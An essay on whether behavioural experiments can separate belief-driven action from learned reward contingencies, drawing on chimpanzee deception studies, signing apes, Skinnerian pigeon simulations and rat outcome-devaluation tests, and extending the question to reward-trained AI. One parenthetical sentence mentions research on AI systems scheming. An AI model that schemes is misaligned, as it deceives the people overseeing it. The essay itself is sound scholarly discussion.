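# Whether behavioural tests can tell beliefs from learned contingencies in animals and AI systems

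## Two explanations of the same behaviour

Psychologists and philosophers broadly explain an animal's behaviour either by what the animal believes, wants or intends (a mental-state explanation) or by its past, in which similar acts in similar situations led to food or some other reward (a learned-contingency explanation). The two explanations often predict the same behaviour, and since the late 1970s researchers have argued about whether any experiment on behaviour alone could tell them apart. The argument began with animals and now extends to language models and AI agents, much of whose behaviour also comes from training that rewards some outputs over others.

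*Animal mindreading* (Cecilia Heyes, 2014) describes a simple case, a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Guy Woodruff and David Premack. Each chimpanzee watched someone put food in one of two containers, both out of its reach. A trainer then came in, with instructions to search whichever container the chimpanzee seemed to indicate by pointing or by the way it faced. On some trials the trainer wore green and handed over any food he found. On others the trainer wore white and kept the food. The chimpanzees learned to direct the trainer in green to the baited container and the trainer in white to the empty one.

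The chimpanzees' pointing can be explained as deception or as a habit learned from rewards. If it was deception, a chimpanzee wanted the food, expected the man in white to keep it, and pointed to the empty container to give him a false belief about where the food was. But it could have learned to do the same from the rewards alone. The chimpanzee got food if the man in white searched the wrong container and nothing if he searched the right one, and with the man in green the rewards were reversed. An animal that had only learned that pointing to the empty container brings food when the white outfit is present would have behaved the same way. Heyes reports that Premack himself came to accept that the results were no evidence of intentional deception.

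Published accounts disagree about how well the animals performed. *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998), an earlier review, reports that all four chimpanzees pointed reliably in both directions after 120 trials. *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006) reports that only two learned to stop indicating the food to the competitor, and that this took dozens of trials. The learning was slow in both accounts. Hare and colleagues think that this slowness, and the poor transfer of such skills to new settings, make it plausible that the animals relied on a cue such as the competitor's costume. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because a chimpanzee that understood false belief might still need dozens of trials to learn that this man, unlike nearly every other human it had met, does not share.

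### Contingencies, beliefs and desires

The learned explanation draws on operant learning, also called instrumental learning, in which an act becomes more or less frequent because of what followed it. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more. The rat learns a contingency, which is how the outcome depends on the situation and the act. If food arrived just as often whatever the rat did, there would be no contingency to learn. In the pointing experiment, the colour of the trainer's clothes is part of the situation, so the animal has to learn which act leads to a reward when the trainer wears each colour.

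Operant learning is a form of associative learning, which has been found in almost every kind of animal tested for it. Heyes, in *Simple minds*, lists evidence from fish, reptiles, honey bees, garden snails and flatworms. So it is always reasonable to suggest that a chimpanzee has learned something by association.

A belief, by contrast, is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, and it can be false. A desire represents how the agent would like the world to be. An intention is a settled aim to do something, usually for the sake of something else. These states explain actions together. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If either changed, she would probably leave it at home.

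### An agent's own beliefs and its beliefs about others

Discussions of the chimpanzees often confuse whether an animal's own beliefs and desires cause its behaviour with whether it represents another individual's beliefs or other mental states. Psychologists call the second capacity mindreading, or theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) started the research on it with a chimpanzee named Sarah, who watched videotapes of people facing problems and picked out photographs that showed the solutions. According to Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues argued in 1978, with data from their own chimpanzees, that chimpanzees could solve such tasks by simple learned association.

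An animal could have beliefs without being a mindreader. Suppose that a chimpanzee wants the food, and believes that pointing to the empty container will get it the food whenever the man in white is there. This desire and belief together explain the pointing, but neither is about what the man thinks. It is harder to imagine a mindreader without beliefs, because an animal that represents what others believe must itself be representing something. So evidence of mindreading would presumably also be evidence that the animal has beliefs, or something close to them.

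Each question has its own alternative explanation based on learning. For the question of whether the chimpanzee acts on beliefs of its own, the alternative is plain operant learning. Reward has strengthened pointing to the empty container in the presence of white clothes, so the sight of white now triggers the pointing, without any belief about what it will bring. For the question of mindreading, the alternative is behaviour-reading. The chimpanzee has learned how men in white behave, and it predicts from the clothes and its own pointing where this man will search and what he will do with the food, without any beliefs about his mind.

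An example in Heyes's 1998 review distinguishes mindreading from behaviour-reading fairly sharply. One chimpanzee, Al, notices that it is daylight, that another chimpanzee, Bert, has his eyes open, and that nothing stands between Bert's eyes and a predator. If Al is a mindreader, he infers that Bert sees the predator and uses this to explain why Bert runs. If Al is a behaviour-reader, he links the open eyes and the clear line of sight directly to the running. Heyes allows that a behaviour-reader might still use abstract concepts and draw inferences, so long as the concepts are all of things it can observe.

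### The argument that behaviour cannot decide

Put generally, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. An agent does a certain act in a certain kind of situation, and someone proposes that it does so because of what it believes and wants.
2. In the agent's past, similar acts in similar situations brought reward.
3. A past like that can produce the act through operant learning, even in an agent that believes and wants nothing.
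4. Both explanations therefore predict the act.
5. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more probable on the one than on the other.
6. So the act supports neither explanation over the other.
7. Whatever further test a researcher devises, some past contingency could account for the result equally well.
8. So no behavioural test can show which explanation is right.

Step 5 is a consequence of Bayes' theorem. Write M for the mental-state explanation, L for the learned one and E for the observed behaviour. Then

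P(M | E) / P(L | E) = [P(M) / P(L)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | L)]

The left side is the odds between the two explanations after taking the evidence into account. If both predict the behaviour with equal confidence, the last fraction is one and the odds don't change. A researcher therefore needs a contrasting prediction, which is an outcome that is much more likely under one explanation than the other, even if neither explanation rules it out.

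Steps 1 to 6 are hard to fault for the pointing experiment. Step 7 is the problem, because the statement that the two explanations make "no contrasting predictions" can express claims of very different strength.

They may only mean that no experiment so far has separated the two. This is roughly Heyes's position on mindreading. In a 2014 paper she judges all the recent results at least as likely to come from animals that use only what they can observe, but she also recommends experiments that might do better. Her discussion of another chimpanzee study, by Horner and colleagues, shows how two explanations can fit the same results. Six female chimpanzees chose between tokens of two colours. One colour earned banana for the chooser alone, while the other also earned some for a partner next door, and the choosers favoured the second. Horner and colleagues took this as a sign that chimpanzees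 are sensitive to the needs of others. But the banana came wrapped in noisy paper, and Heyes suggests that the chimpanzees may have come to like the rustling because it regularly preceded eating banana. The token that fed both animals produced rustling twice instead of once. When no partner was present the choosers picked at random, which both explanations predict. Wrapping the partner's banana in something silent could probably separate them. The preference should disappear if it depended on the rustling, but remain if the chooser was responding to her partner's needs, since she could still see her partner eat.

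A stronger claim is that no test of a certain kind can separate the explanations. Any procedure that rewards correct choices over many trials, as Woodruff and Premack's did, gives the animal a chance to learn the rule the experimenter hopes to exclude. Tests without training avoid this, but nobody knows what the animal learned before the test. Some critics of mindreading research go further and argue that every mindreading hypothesis has a behaviour-reading counterpart that predicts the same results, an objection known as the logical problem. If a claim about a whole kind of test is right, more trials won't separate the explanations, and researchers should look for a different kind of test.

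The strongest claim is that no possible behavioural test could tell beliefs from learned contingencies. Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases where the evidence is compatible with more than one theory. Often this is temporary, because nobody has done the right experiment yet. On the strongest claim, it would persist even after every possible behavioural experiment. A long list of ambiguous experiments could not establish this, because the claim also covers tests nobody has thought of. It would need a general argument, and a single clear counterexample would refute it.

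A learned explanation can be tested if it is specific. "Pointing to the empty container is rewarded when the trainer wears white" could easily turn out to be false, because it predicts that the chimpanzee will point the competitive trainer to the food if he wears green. If the chimpanzee misleads him anyway, someone might propose that it had learned his face rather than his clothes, which is a new hypothesis that can also be tested. But "some past contingency or other produced this" predicts nothing, because it fits whatever the chimpanzee does. Step 7 looks irresistible only when the learned explanation is this vague.

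Mental-state explanations are just as easy to adjust to fit a result. A chimpanzee that fails to mislead the trainer may not have been hungry, or may have thought the trainer already knew where the food was. When both kinds of explanation fit the behaviour, simplicity is not a reason to prefer the learned one. In *Simple minds*, Heyes finds no good justification for the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule favouring "lower" over "higher" explanations, which many students of animal behaviour have cited to support that preference. She advises spelling out both explanations until their predictions differ, then testing those predictions.

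### Learning history and present control

Step 3 is also ambiguous. Operant learning explains how a behaviour came about, whereas belief and desire are supposed to produce it now. A cook who burns his fingers on a pan comes to believe that the handle gets hot. Evidence that reward or punishment shaped a behaviour therefore does not rule out that a belief causes it.

Heyes's 1998 review illustrates this with an anecdote about a baboon at Gilgil, in Kenya. A male had caught an antelope and was unlikely to share it. A female edged up and groomed him until he lolled back, then grabbed the carcass and ran. She may have planned to deceive him, or she may have been lucky. She may also have snatched food many times before, succeeded only when the owner was lying down, and so come to associate supine animals with successful theft. Or she may have reasoned, from watching other baboons, that it is fairly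 safe to steal from one who is lying back. Whether she acquired the tactic by association or by reasoning, she would be responding to the male's posture and not his state of mind, so proof that she had reasoned would not prove that she read his mind. In her later paper, Heyes adds that such knowledge could even be partly inborn and would explain the behaviour just as well.

To find out what currently controls a behaviour, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the behaviour changes. In outcome devaluation, for instance, she makes the food unattractive to rats after training and checks whether they immediately press the lever less. A more radical view is that some learned contingencies are beliefs, in which case the two explanations don't compete.

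### Cognitive dissonance in pigeons

The same difficulty arises with other animals and other behaviours. Zentall (2016), in *Cognitive dissonance or contrast?*, discusses a case in pigeons. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own conduct, and people often relieve it by changing a belief. In a 1959 study, participants who first had to read embarrassing sexual material aloud rated a group discussion as more interesting than did participants who had read milder material. The usual explanation is that they had to justify what they had gone through.

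The pigeons began each trial with a white light. On some trials, a single peck replaced it with a choice of two colours, one of which, say red, led to food. On others, it took 20 pecks, and then a different colour, say green, led to the same food. When the pigeons later chose between red and green, they preferred green. Not every laboratory has reproduced this effect, but if it is real, pigeons might be justifying their effort, as people seem to. Zentall prefers an explanation that doesn't require a belief, which he calls within-trial contrast. Pecking makes the trial worse, and the colour that signals food then makes it better. The improvement is larger after 20 pecks than after one, so green acquires more value.

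Contrast also predicts that any unpleasant event should raise the value of what follows. Zentall cites pigeons that preferred a colour that came after a six-second delay, and starlings that preferred a colour they had met when hungrier. Neither waiting nor hunger is effort in the ordinary sense, which seems to count against justification of effort. But a defender of dissonance could reply that a bird that has waited also has something to justify. The dissonance hypothesis does not specify which beliefs a pigeon has or when they conflict, so it is hard to say what would refute it.

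In *Experiment versus analogy in the search for animal sentience* (2017), a reply to Zentall, the experimental psychologist Geoffrey Hall writes that researchers can often choose between rival accounts of an animal's behaviour by testing their different predictions. When one of the accounts refers to a mental state, however, he says such a test "can be hard to find", though he does not claim that no test could ever work. Researchers may then have to fall back on analogy with human behaviour and experience, which Hall concedes is unsatisfactory in many ways.

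Others in the same exchange were more hopeful about experiments. Smith (2017), in *Establishing that contrast is cognitive dissonance*, proposes testing whether dissonance and contrast share a physiology, whether the same individuals are prone to both, and whether the same manipulations affect both. Positive results would suggest a common mechanism, but not that it involves beliefs. Eisenreich and Hayden, in *Choice-induced preference* (2017), agree that contrast is enough to explain many of the findings in animals but doubt that it is enough to explain those in monkeys and humans.

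It is also unclear whether analogy with humans favours the mental-state explanation. Zentall reports that human adults given a version of the pigeons' task also came to prefer the shapes that followed more work, and that afterwards they were generally unaware that the shapes and the work were related. If people can acquire the preference without noticing what it depends on, the same preference in a pigeon is weak evidence of a conflict between beliefs, unless beliefs can conflict without the believer noticing.

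## Signing apes and pigeons trained to communicate

We usually find out what people believe by asking them. In the 1960s and 1970s several American laboratories hoped to do the same with apes. Earlier attempts to teach chimpanzees to speak had failed, probably because of the shape of their vocal tracts, so Allen and Beatrix Gardner tried American Sign Language. In 1966 they began raising Washoe, a ten-month-old chimpanzee, among people who signed to her and to one another all day. Hixson (1998), in *Ape Language Research*, puts her vocabulary under the Gardners at 132 signs. David Premack taught a chimpanzee named Sarah to use plastic chips as words, and another chimpanzee, Lana, pressed keys marked with symbols to ask a machine for food, music or slides.

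The apes' combinations of symbols attracted the most attention. When Washoe saw a swan and someone asked her what it was, she signed "water" and then "bird". A new combination like this seems hard to explain as a learned contingency, since nobody could have rewarded it before.

### Nim and the video records

In 1973 Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, started his own project with an infant male chimpanzee called Nim, to find out whether an ape's combinations of signs followed a grammar. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) analysed more than 19,000 combinations from the teachers' reports. The two-sign combinations had a fairly regular order. For example, Nim put a verb before "me" or "Nim" 788 times, but after either sign only 158 times.

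Terrace and colleagues rejected two simple explanations of this order. The first was that Nim had memorised the sequences one by one. This was unlikely because he produced more than 2,700 different combinations of two and three signs, and his teachers never required him to combine signs. The second was that he habitually put some signs first and others last. If so, the frequency of each pair should have been predictable from how often each of its signs appeared in each position. The correlation between predicted and observed frequencies was close to zero, so at this stage the evidence for a grammar seemed fairly good.

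The researchers then went through three and a half hours of videotape frame by frame. About 87 percent of Nim's utterances followed a teacher's utterance without a clear pause, compared with about 69 percent for young children talking to adults. Nim only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs in 39 percent of these utterances, whereas such repetition made up 18 percent of the children's utterances. He seldom added to what the teacher had signed, and in 71 percent of the utterances examined he signed at the same time as the teacher, usually because he had interrupted. The average length of his utterances stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs for 19 months, while his vocabulary more than doubled. His longest utterance, a request for an orange, had 16 signs but only five different ones.

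Neither Nim's teachers nor the fluent signers who came to watch had noticed how much he depended on prompts. Terrace recalls in Scientific American's *Project Nim* that the teachers made the same signs about a quarter of a second before Nim did, and that he had missed this because he was watching Nim's hands. (Critics of research on scheming by AI systems have since held up the ape-language studies as a warning.)

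Films of other apes showed the same thing. In one, Washoe signs "baby in my drink" about a doll in a cup, which the film presents as a creative use of language. Terrace and colleagues note that her teacher pointed to the doll and then the cup, following the order of the English phrase, and that the teacher had drilled Washoe on "baby in shoe" and "apple in hat" in the preceding scene. Washoe had also often answered the question "what that?" about birds and about bodies of water, so when she signed "water bird", she may have been naming the water and then the bird.

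Terrace and colleagues concluded that apes sign mostly because people require them to sign to get something. This is good evidence against Nim having made sentences, but much weaker evidence against his having beliefs and desires. A chimpanzee that wants an orange and believes that signing will bring one would also sign for rewards, and would copy a teacher if copying worked.

### The ape researchers' replies

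The Gardners and Francine Patterson, who taught signs to a gorilla named Koko, disputed Terrace's conclusions on methodological grounds. In *In the Beginning Was the "Name"* (1985), Terrace answers that they had not described their own procedures fully enough for anyone to judge these criticisms. He also complains that nobody had produced transcripts of unedited recordings showing an ape's spontaneous combinations, except in the case of Chantek, an orangutan whose trainer classed 37 percent of his utterances as spontaneous. Terrace notes that even these seemed to be requests.

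Nim may not have been the best test. Hixson reports that he had more than 60 teachers, many of whom knew little sign language when they began, and that he had to sign to get what he wanted, such as signing "tickle" to be tickled. An animal trained mainly to make requests may do little else with signs, even if it could have learned to do more.

The Gardners had better evidence about single signs than about sentences. They showed their chimpanzees new slides while observers who could not see the slides wrote down the signs. Three of the chimpanzees were right on 79 to 88 percent of the slides and a fourth on 54 percent, all far above chance. Another chimpanzee, Loulis, acquired 51 signs from Washoe and her companions without any human signing to him. So the prompting that Terrace found cannot explain everything signing apes did. But the slide tests show only that the animals connected signs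 with kinds of things. A common mistake was to sign "dog" for a cow, as one would expect if a learned response had spread to a similar picture.

Sarah's case is harder to assess. When she was asked in chips what colour an apple is, she answered with the chip for "red", although the chip for "apple" was blue. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* (2022) treats this as a vivid sign that she understood what the symbols meant. Terrace and colleagues thought that the apes' answers to such questions reflected long drilling and having few answers to choose from, usually two. Sarah could have given her answer by learning a direct link between the chip for "apple" and the chip for "red". The 2022 paper also argues that Kanzi, a bonobo, had some grasp of grammar, based on his responses to sentences that still make sense when their nouns are swapped, so this part of the dispute remains unresolved.

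### Two chimpanzees and two pigeons

In 1978 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, Duane Rumbaugh and Sally Boysen reported in *Science* that two of their chimpanzees had communicated with symbols. At the time, they were also attributing Sarah's success with Premack's videotapes to association. Each of their chimpanzees learned to name foods by pressing keys and to ask for hidden food by its symbol. In the main test, one chimpanzee watched an experimenter hide a food, then pressed the food's symbol while the other looked on. If the second chimpanzee asked for the right food, both got some.

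Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and Boysen (1978), in *Linguistically mediated tool use and exchange by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, describe a related experiment in which one chimpanzee used a keyboard to ask another for a tool it needed to get food, and the other chose the tool from six. The two shared the food and readily exchanged roles. They succeeded 92 percent of the time, even with no person in the room. When the experimenters switched off the keyboards, success fell to 10 percent, although the chimpanzees could still see, hear and gesture to each other.

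The keyboard control shows that the information travelled through the symbols, but it does not help to decide between the two explanations. The chimpanzees should fail without the keyboards whether they meant to tell each other something or had each learned to respond to a lit symbol in a way that led to food.

Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner, the psychologist most closely associated with operant learning, set out to build a similar exchange from scratch. In *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)* (1980), they used two moderately hungry birds called Jack and Jill, which they trained separately for five weeks before testing them together.

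1. Both birds learned to match three colours with letters. Jill saw a red, green or yellow light and pecked R, G or Y. Jack saw a letter and pecked the colour. Correct pecks brought grain, and after a mistake the chamber went dark for several seconds. Within three weeks both were right more than 90 percent of the time.
2. The experimenters moved Jill's light back, a little at a time, until it was five centimetres behind the panel. They then gradually covered the opening with a curtain, and Jill learned to push her head through it to see the colour.
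3. Jack learned to peck a key marked WHAT COLOR? to obtain a letter.
4. Jack learned to peck a THANK YOU key, which gave the informer grain, before choosing a colour. His accuracy fell at first but was back above 90 percent in five days.
5. The experimenters put the birds side by side with a clear partition between them. In the first session they got more than half the trials right, when random pecking by both would have succeeded about 11 percent of the time. After five days of living together in the chamber, they passed 90 percent.

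In the finished exchange, Jack pecked WHAT COLOR? and Jill looked behind the curtain and pecked a letter. Jack then pecked THANK YOU, which gave Jill food, and the matching colour, which gave him food. When the experimenters covered Jill's letters, Jack's accuracy over 135 trials dropped to 30 percent, about what he would score by guessing among three colours.

Most of the paper describes this as a conversation in which one bird asks for information and the other supplies it. Near the end, in a passage beginning "It has not escaped our notice", Epstein and colleagues explain the same exchange in terms of contingencies. On this account, Jack pecked WHAT COLOR? because doing so had reliably led to a lit letter, and when a letter was lit, pecking THANK YOU and then a colour had led to grain. Jill looked behind the curtain because, when Jack's key was lit, looking there and pecking the right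 letter had led to grain. Epstein and colleagues add that a similar account could cover the chimpanzees and comparable human language, though the claim about human language goes well beyond what an experiment with two pigeons could establish.

The pigeons used three colours, whereas the chimpanzees had 11 foods. The letters also never changed places, so Jack may have relied partly on the position of the lit key. However, Epstein (1981) observes in *On Pigeons and People* that in the main chimpanzee experiment, a person started every exchange and the second animal might have just copied the first one's symbol. Jack started each exchange himself and had to translate a letter into a colour. When Jack was about to press THANK YOU, Jill pecked rapidly at the partition, as if to hurry him. Epstein attributes this to pigeons' tendency to peck at whatever reliably precedes food.

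### Notes, insight, self-awareness and lying

Epstein and his colleagues went on to imitate several other performances that psychologists had taken as signs of higher mental abilities. In the first, which followed directly from the Jack and Jill experiment, each bird learned the other's role, and the experimenters then removed the partition and left each bird alone with both panels. Within about 20 minutes, a bird would look at the hidden colour, peck its letter, walk to the other side, look back at the lit letter and peck the colour. It could have skipped the letter and still earned the grain. The birds stopped pecking letters when the experimenters took the curtain away and began again when they put it back or added a delay, so it looks very much as if the birds made notes when they needed them.

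Nobody had rewarded that whole sequence before, but each part of it came from training. "Water bird" and other creative combinations could likewise be new as a whole and still result from past rewards.

The "insight" experiment used a problem that Wolfgang Köhler had set chimpanzees, in which he hung a banana out of reach and left a box some way off. A chimpanzee called Sultan solved it in about five minutes. After jumping uselessly, he paced about, suddenly moved the box towards the banana, climbed on it and leapt. Epstein's pigeons learned separately to push a box around and to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana. They also spent time with the banana out of reach until they gave up jumping and flying at it. In the test, the banana hung in one corner and a movable box stood in another. The first bird looked back and forth between them, pushed the box towards the banana, stopped, climbed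 and pecked, in less than a minute. Two others took about 10 and 24 minutes. Control birds showed that birds needed to have learned both pushing and climbing. In the fuller study by Epstein and others, published in *Nature* in 1984, success again depended on which component skills a bird had learned.

The bird had never needed to push the box to reach a banana, so its pushing still needs an explanation. Discussing a more complicated box problem, Epstein (1987) argues in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires* that when recently successful behaviour stops working, behaviour that worked earlier in similar conditions tends to come back.

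Epstein, Lanza and Skinner modelled their study of "self-awareness" in pigeons, published in 1981, on a test by Gordon Gallup. He had found that chimpanzees with long experience of mirrors could use one to find a mark on their own bodies that they could not see directly. Gallup took this to show that they had a concept of themselves. Epstein, Lanza and Skinner first rewarded three pigeons for pecking blue dots on their own bodies, without a mirror. Separately, they rewarded the birds for looking in a mirror and then turning to peck the place on the wall where a dot had just flashed. For the test, they stuck a dot on each bird's breast and fitted a bib that hid it whenever the bird lowered its head. No bird pecked at the dot while the mirror was covered. Once it was uncovered, the birds began within seconds to bob and peck at the matching place on the bib, although they got no food for it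 and had never seen a dot on themselves in a mirror.

Epstein doubts that "self-concept" is a useful scientific category, but he mentions two other possible conclusions. One is that the mirror test is a poor measure of a self-concept in apes. The other, which nothing in the birds' behaviour rules out, is that pigeons have a self-concept too.

The "lying" study, which Lanza, James Starr and Skinner published in 1982, again had pigeons report hidden colours to each other. When the experimenters rewarded reports of red more generously than reports of yellow or green, both birds for a time reported other colours as red. Like Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees, they gave false signals that benefited them, and here the experimenters knew exactly when and why the benefit began. But people also lie more when they gain more from it, so the effect of the reward does not by itself show that a liar has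 no intention to deceive.

### Sufficient causes and actual causes

The pigeon experiments show that a certain history is sufficient for a behaviour, at least in pigeons, but not that a similar history caused the behaviour in Sultan or in Gallup's chimpanzees.

Epstein mostly respects this distinction. He claims to offer a "plausible account" of how such behaviour arises, and says the account is stronger if the original subjects can be shown to have had the experiences in question. He compares his project to Stanley Miller's experiments in the 1950s, which produced amino acids under conditions then thought typical of the early Earth. The comparison also exposes a weakness in his approach, perhaps more than he intended. He mentions that other scientists had begun to challenge the prevailing theory of the early Earth, and Miller's chemistry would work just as well if those conditions had never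 existed there.

Gallup's chimpanzees had probably touched their own faces often and had about ten days to learn how mirrors work, which gives Epstein's account of their behaviour some independent support. His explanation of why a macaque failed Gallup's test after 2,400 hours with a mirror is less convincing. He suggests that the macaque may have had fewer opportunities to discover how mirrors work because it moved faster. That could be true, but without a way to check it, such a vague appeal to past contingencies could explain any result. According to *On the Columban Simulations* (Epstein, 1985), Gallup was just as deflationary about pigeons, dismissing their apparent imitation of each other on the grounds that one bird had merely drawn another's attention to a place.

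The pigeon experiments do weaken the case for the mental-state explanation, and probability theory shows by how much. Let E be the ape's behaviour, L the learned explanation and h a possible learning history. Then

P(E | L) = Σ P(h | L) × P(E | h, L)

where the sum runs over all the histories the ape might have had. A pigeon experiment is evidence that P(E | h, L) is high for one particular h. It says nothing about P(h | L), the probability that the ape had that history.

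Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance the ape had the relevant history, and that this history would produce the behaviour 90 percent of the time. If no other history would produce it, P(E | L) is 0.09. If the mental-state explanation gives the behaviour a probability of 0.45, the behaviour favours that explanation by five to one. Before the pigeon experiments, someone might have thought that no history of reward could produce the behaviour, which would have made the ratio enormous.

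The calculation treats the trained pigeons as examples of learning without belief, but nobody has shown that they learned without forming beliefs. Like the cook with the hot pan, Jack may have come to believe something from his training, in his case that pecking WHAT COLOR? produces a letter.

### Learning history as evidence

In the example above, most of the uncertainty is about whether the ape had the relevant history. If records show that it did, the learned explanation gives the behaviour a probability of 0.9. No explanation can give it a probability above 1, so the behaviour can favour the mental-state explanation by a factor of at most about 1.1. If records show that the ape did not have that history, the learned explanation gives the behaviour a very low probability, and the behaviour is strong evidence against that explanation. How much the same behaviour counts as evidence therefore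 depends on the animal's history.

The ape-language dispute depended on evidence about how the apes were trained. The scene in which Washoe's teacher drilled her on "baby in shoe" weakened the claim about "baby in my drink" more than any close study of the phrase could have. Training records sometimes helped the apes' defenders too. Nim's teachers had never required him to combine signs, so it was hard to argue that he had learned thousands of combinations by rote.

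The experimenters could also change the pigeons' history, for instance by leaving out the training in pushing, to see whether the performance disappeared. They did not know everything about the birds' histories, since Jack and Jill had both taken part in earlier experiments, though none involved communication. Researchers who study apes raised elsewhere usually know much less. Köhler could not say what Sultan had done with boxes before arriving, and nobody could responsibly raise dozens of chimpanzees while withholding different childhood experiences from them.

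## Rats pressing levers, and tests that separate habit from purpose

After a rat learns to press a lever for food, the pressing alone is almost no evidence of belief. But the experimenter can then make a change to which a rat pressing for a purpose should respond differently from one pressing out of habit. Such experiments probably make the best case so far that purpose and habit predict different behaviour.

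The philosopher Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that we can infer an animal's desires from its behaviour only if we already know its beliefs, and its beliefs only if we already know its desires. A rat that stops pressing may have lost its taste for the food or stopped believing that the lever delivers it. To learn about either, the experimenter has to hold one fixed while varying the other.

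### The belief criterion and the desire criterion

Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, complained that the biologist Donald Griffin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, two influential advocates of describing animals in terms of beliefs, gave scientists no adequate guidance about when not to do so. People attribute intentions even to triangles and circles moving in a film, so the fact that such a description comes naturally is little reason to use it.

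Three years later, in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), she and the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed that an action is intentional if it results from a belief about what the action causes, together with a desire for that outcome. An experimenter can therefore check for both the belief and the desire.

1. The belief criterion: the action changes when she changes what it causes. If pressing no longer brings food, or prevents it from coming, the rat should press less.
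2. The desire criterion: the action changes when she changes how much the animal wants the outcome. If the rat no longer wants the food, it should press less for it.

The belief criterion alone doesn't distinguish belief from operant learning. A rat with no beliefs will also press less once pressing stops producing a reward, because unrewarded pressing weakens. The criterion mainly rules out behaviour that persists whatever its consequences. Ruling out habits requires the desire criterion, which is usually applied through outcome devaluation.

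### Two levers and two foods

Suppose a hungry rat has two levers. One press in five delivers a food pellet on the left lever and a sip of sugar solution on the right. The rat likes both equally, so we can give each a value of 1. After several days, the experimenter removes the levers, lets the rat eat pellets and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few repetitions, the rat hardly touches the pellets, and their value has dropped to, say, 0.1, while the value of sugar is still 1. The experimenter then puts the levers back and watches which one the rat presses.

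Researchers who build learning programs call a learner model-free if it keeps a running score for each action and chooses by comparing the scores. After every press it corrects the score by the rule

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × [r − Q(a)]

where Q(a) is the score for action a, r is the value of whatever the press has just brought (zero if it brought nothing), and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, here 0.1. During training both scores settle at around 0.2, since one press in five brings something worth 1. The illness doesn't alter them. The rat pressed nothing while the pellets were turning nasty, so there was nothing to correct, and the score for the left lever contains no information about pellets, only about how well pressing used to pay.

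A model-based learner stores what each action leads to, and works out the action's value when it has to choose:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a brings outcome o, U(o) is what that outcome is worth to the animal now, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes.

| | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sugar) |
|---|---|---|
| Running score before the illness | 0.2 | 0.2 |
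| Running score after the illness | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability × present value before | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Probability × present value after | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

So a model-based rat should favour the right lever from the start, whereas a model-free rat should press both about equally.

The experimenter runs the test without delivering any food. If the left lever still produced pellets, the model-free rat would press it, get a pellet it now disliked and lower the lever's score. After about 20 presses the score would on average have fallen from 0.2 to about 0.04, and the two rats would behave much the same. Without food, the model-free rat's scores for the two levers fall at the same rate, from 0.2 to 0.18 after one press on each. A preference for the right lever therefore can't come from anything the rat has learned since its illness about what pressing brings.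 Having two levers also helps, because a rat that merely felt unwell would press both less.

### Rats that stop pressing and rats that don't

Adams and Dickinson published the first result of this kind in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe the experiment in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some then fell ill after eating the pellets, while others had the pellets and the illness at separate times. The first group came to eat fewer pellets, and they also pressed less when they got the lever back and pressing it no longer earned pellets.

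Both sets of rats had learned to press in the same way, so running scores can't explain why one set pressed less. A rat that expected pellets from the lever but no longer wanted them would press less. The difference between the two sets is therefore a good answer to the claim that some past contingency could explain any result equally well.

Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had made 100 rewarded presses in training, but kept pressing if they had made 500. An observer could not have told during training that some rats were pressing for pellets and others out of habit. The usual explanation is that habits save effort when the surroundings are stable, so behaviour becomes habitual with practice. Even in rats this doesn't always happen, as Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010. Their rats, trained with two levers and two foods like the imaginary rat above,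 still responded to devaluation after long training.

### Overtraining people

If practice turns purposeful acts into habits in rats, it should do the same in people, but this has been surprisingly hard to show. Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show it in 2009. Their participants earned two kinds of food by pressing keys when they saw certain patterns. They then ate one of the foods until it no longer appealed to them. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that food, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

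de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to produce habits by overtraining. Two other teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also repeated the task and found that people cut back about equally after short and long training. But when they looked at individuals, most participants in both conditions had not cut back at all. The two teams concluded that the task creates habits so effectively that a single day is enough.

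Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest instead that many of these people still wanted the food. They knew nobody would make them eat their winnings immediately, and they may have meant to keep some for later, or pressed because they were bored. In the data from Gera's team, the people whose liking for the food had dropped least also behaved most as if by habit.

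To avoid the problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. They taught 107 students to press for two outcomes, then made one of the outcomes lose them money. Most students stopped pressing for that outcome, and three days of training made them no more habitual than one day. Those who kept pressing for it were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about it. This fits the suggestion well, but it doesn't prove that nobody in the earlier experiments had formed a habit.

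People have also failed to become habitual in a test based on the belief criterion. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, measured contingency in the standard way:

ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

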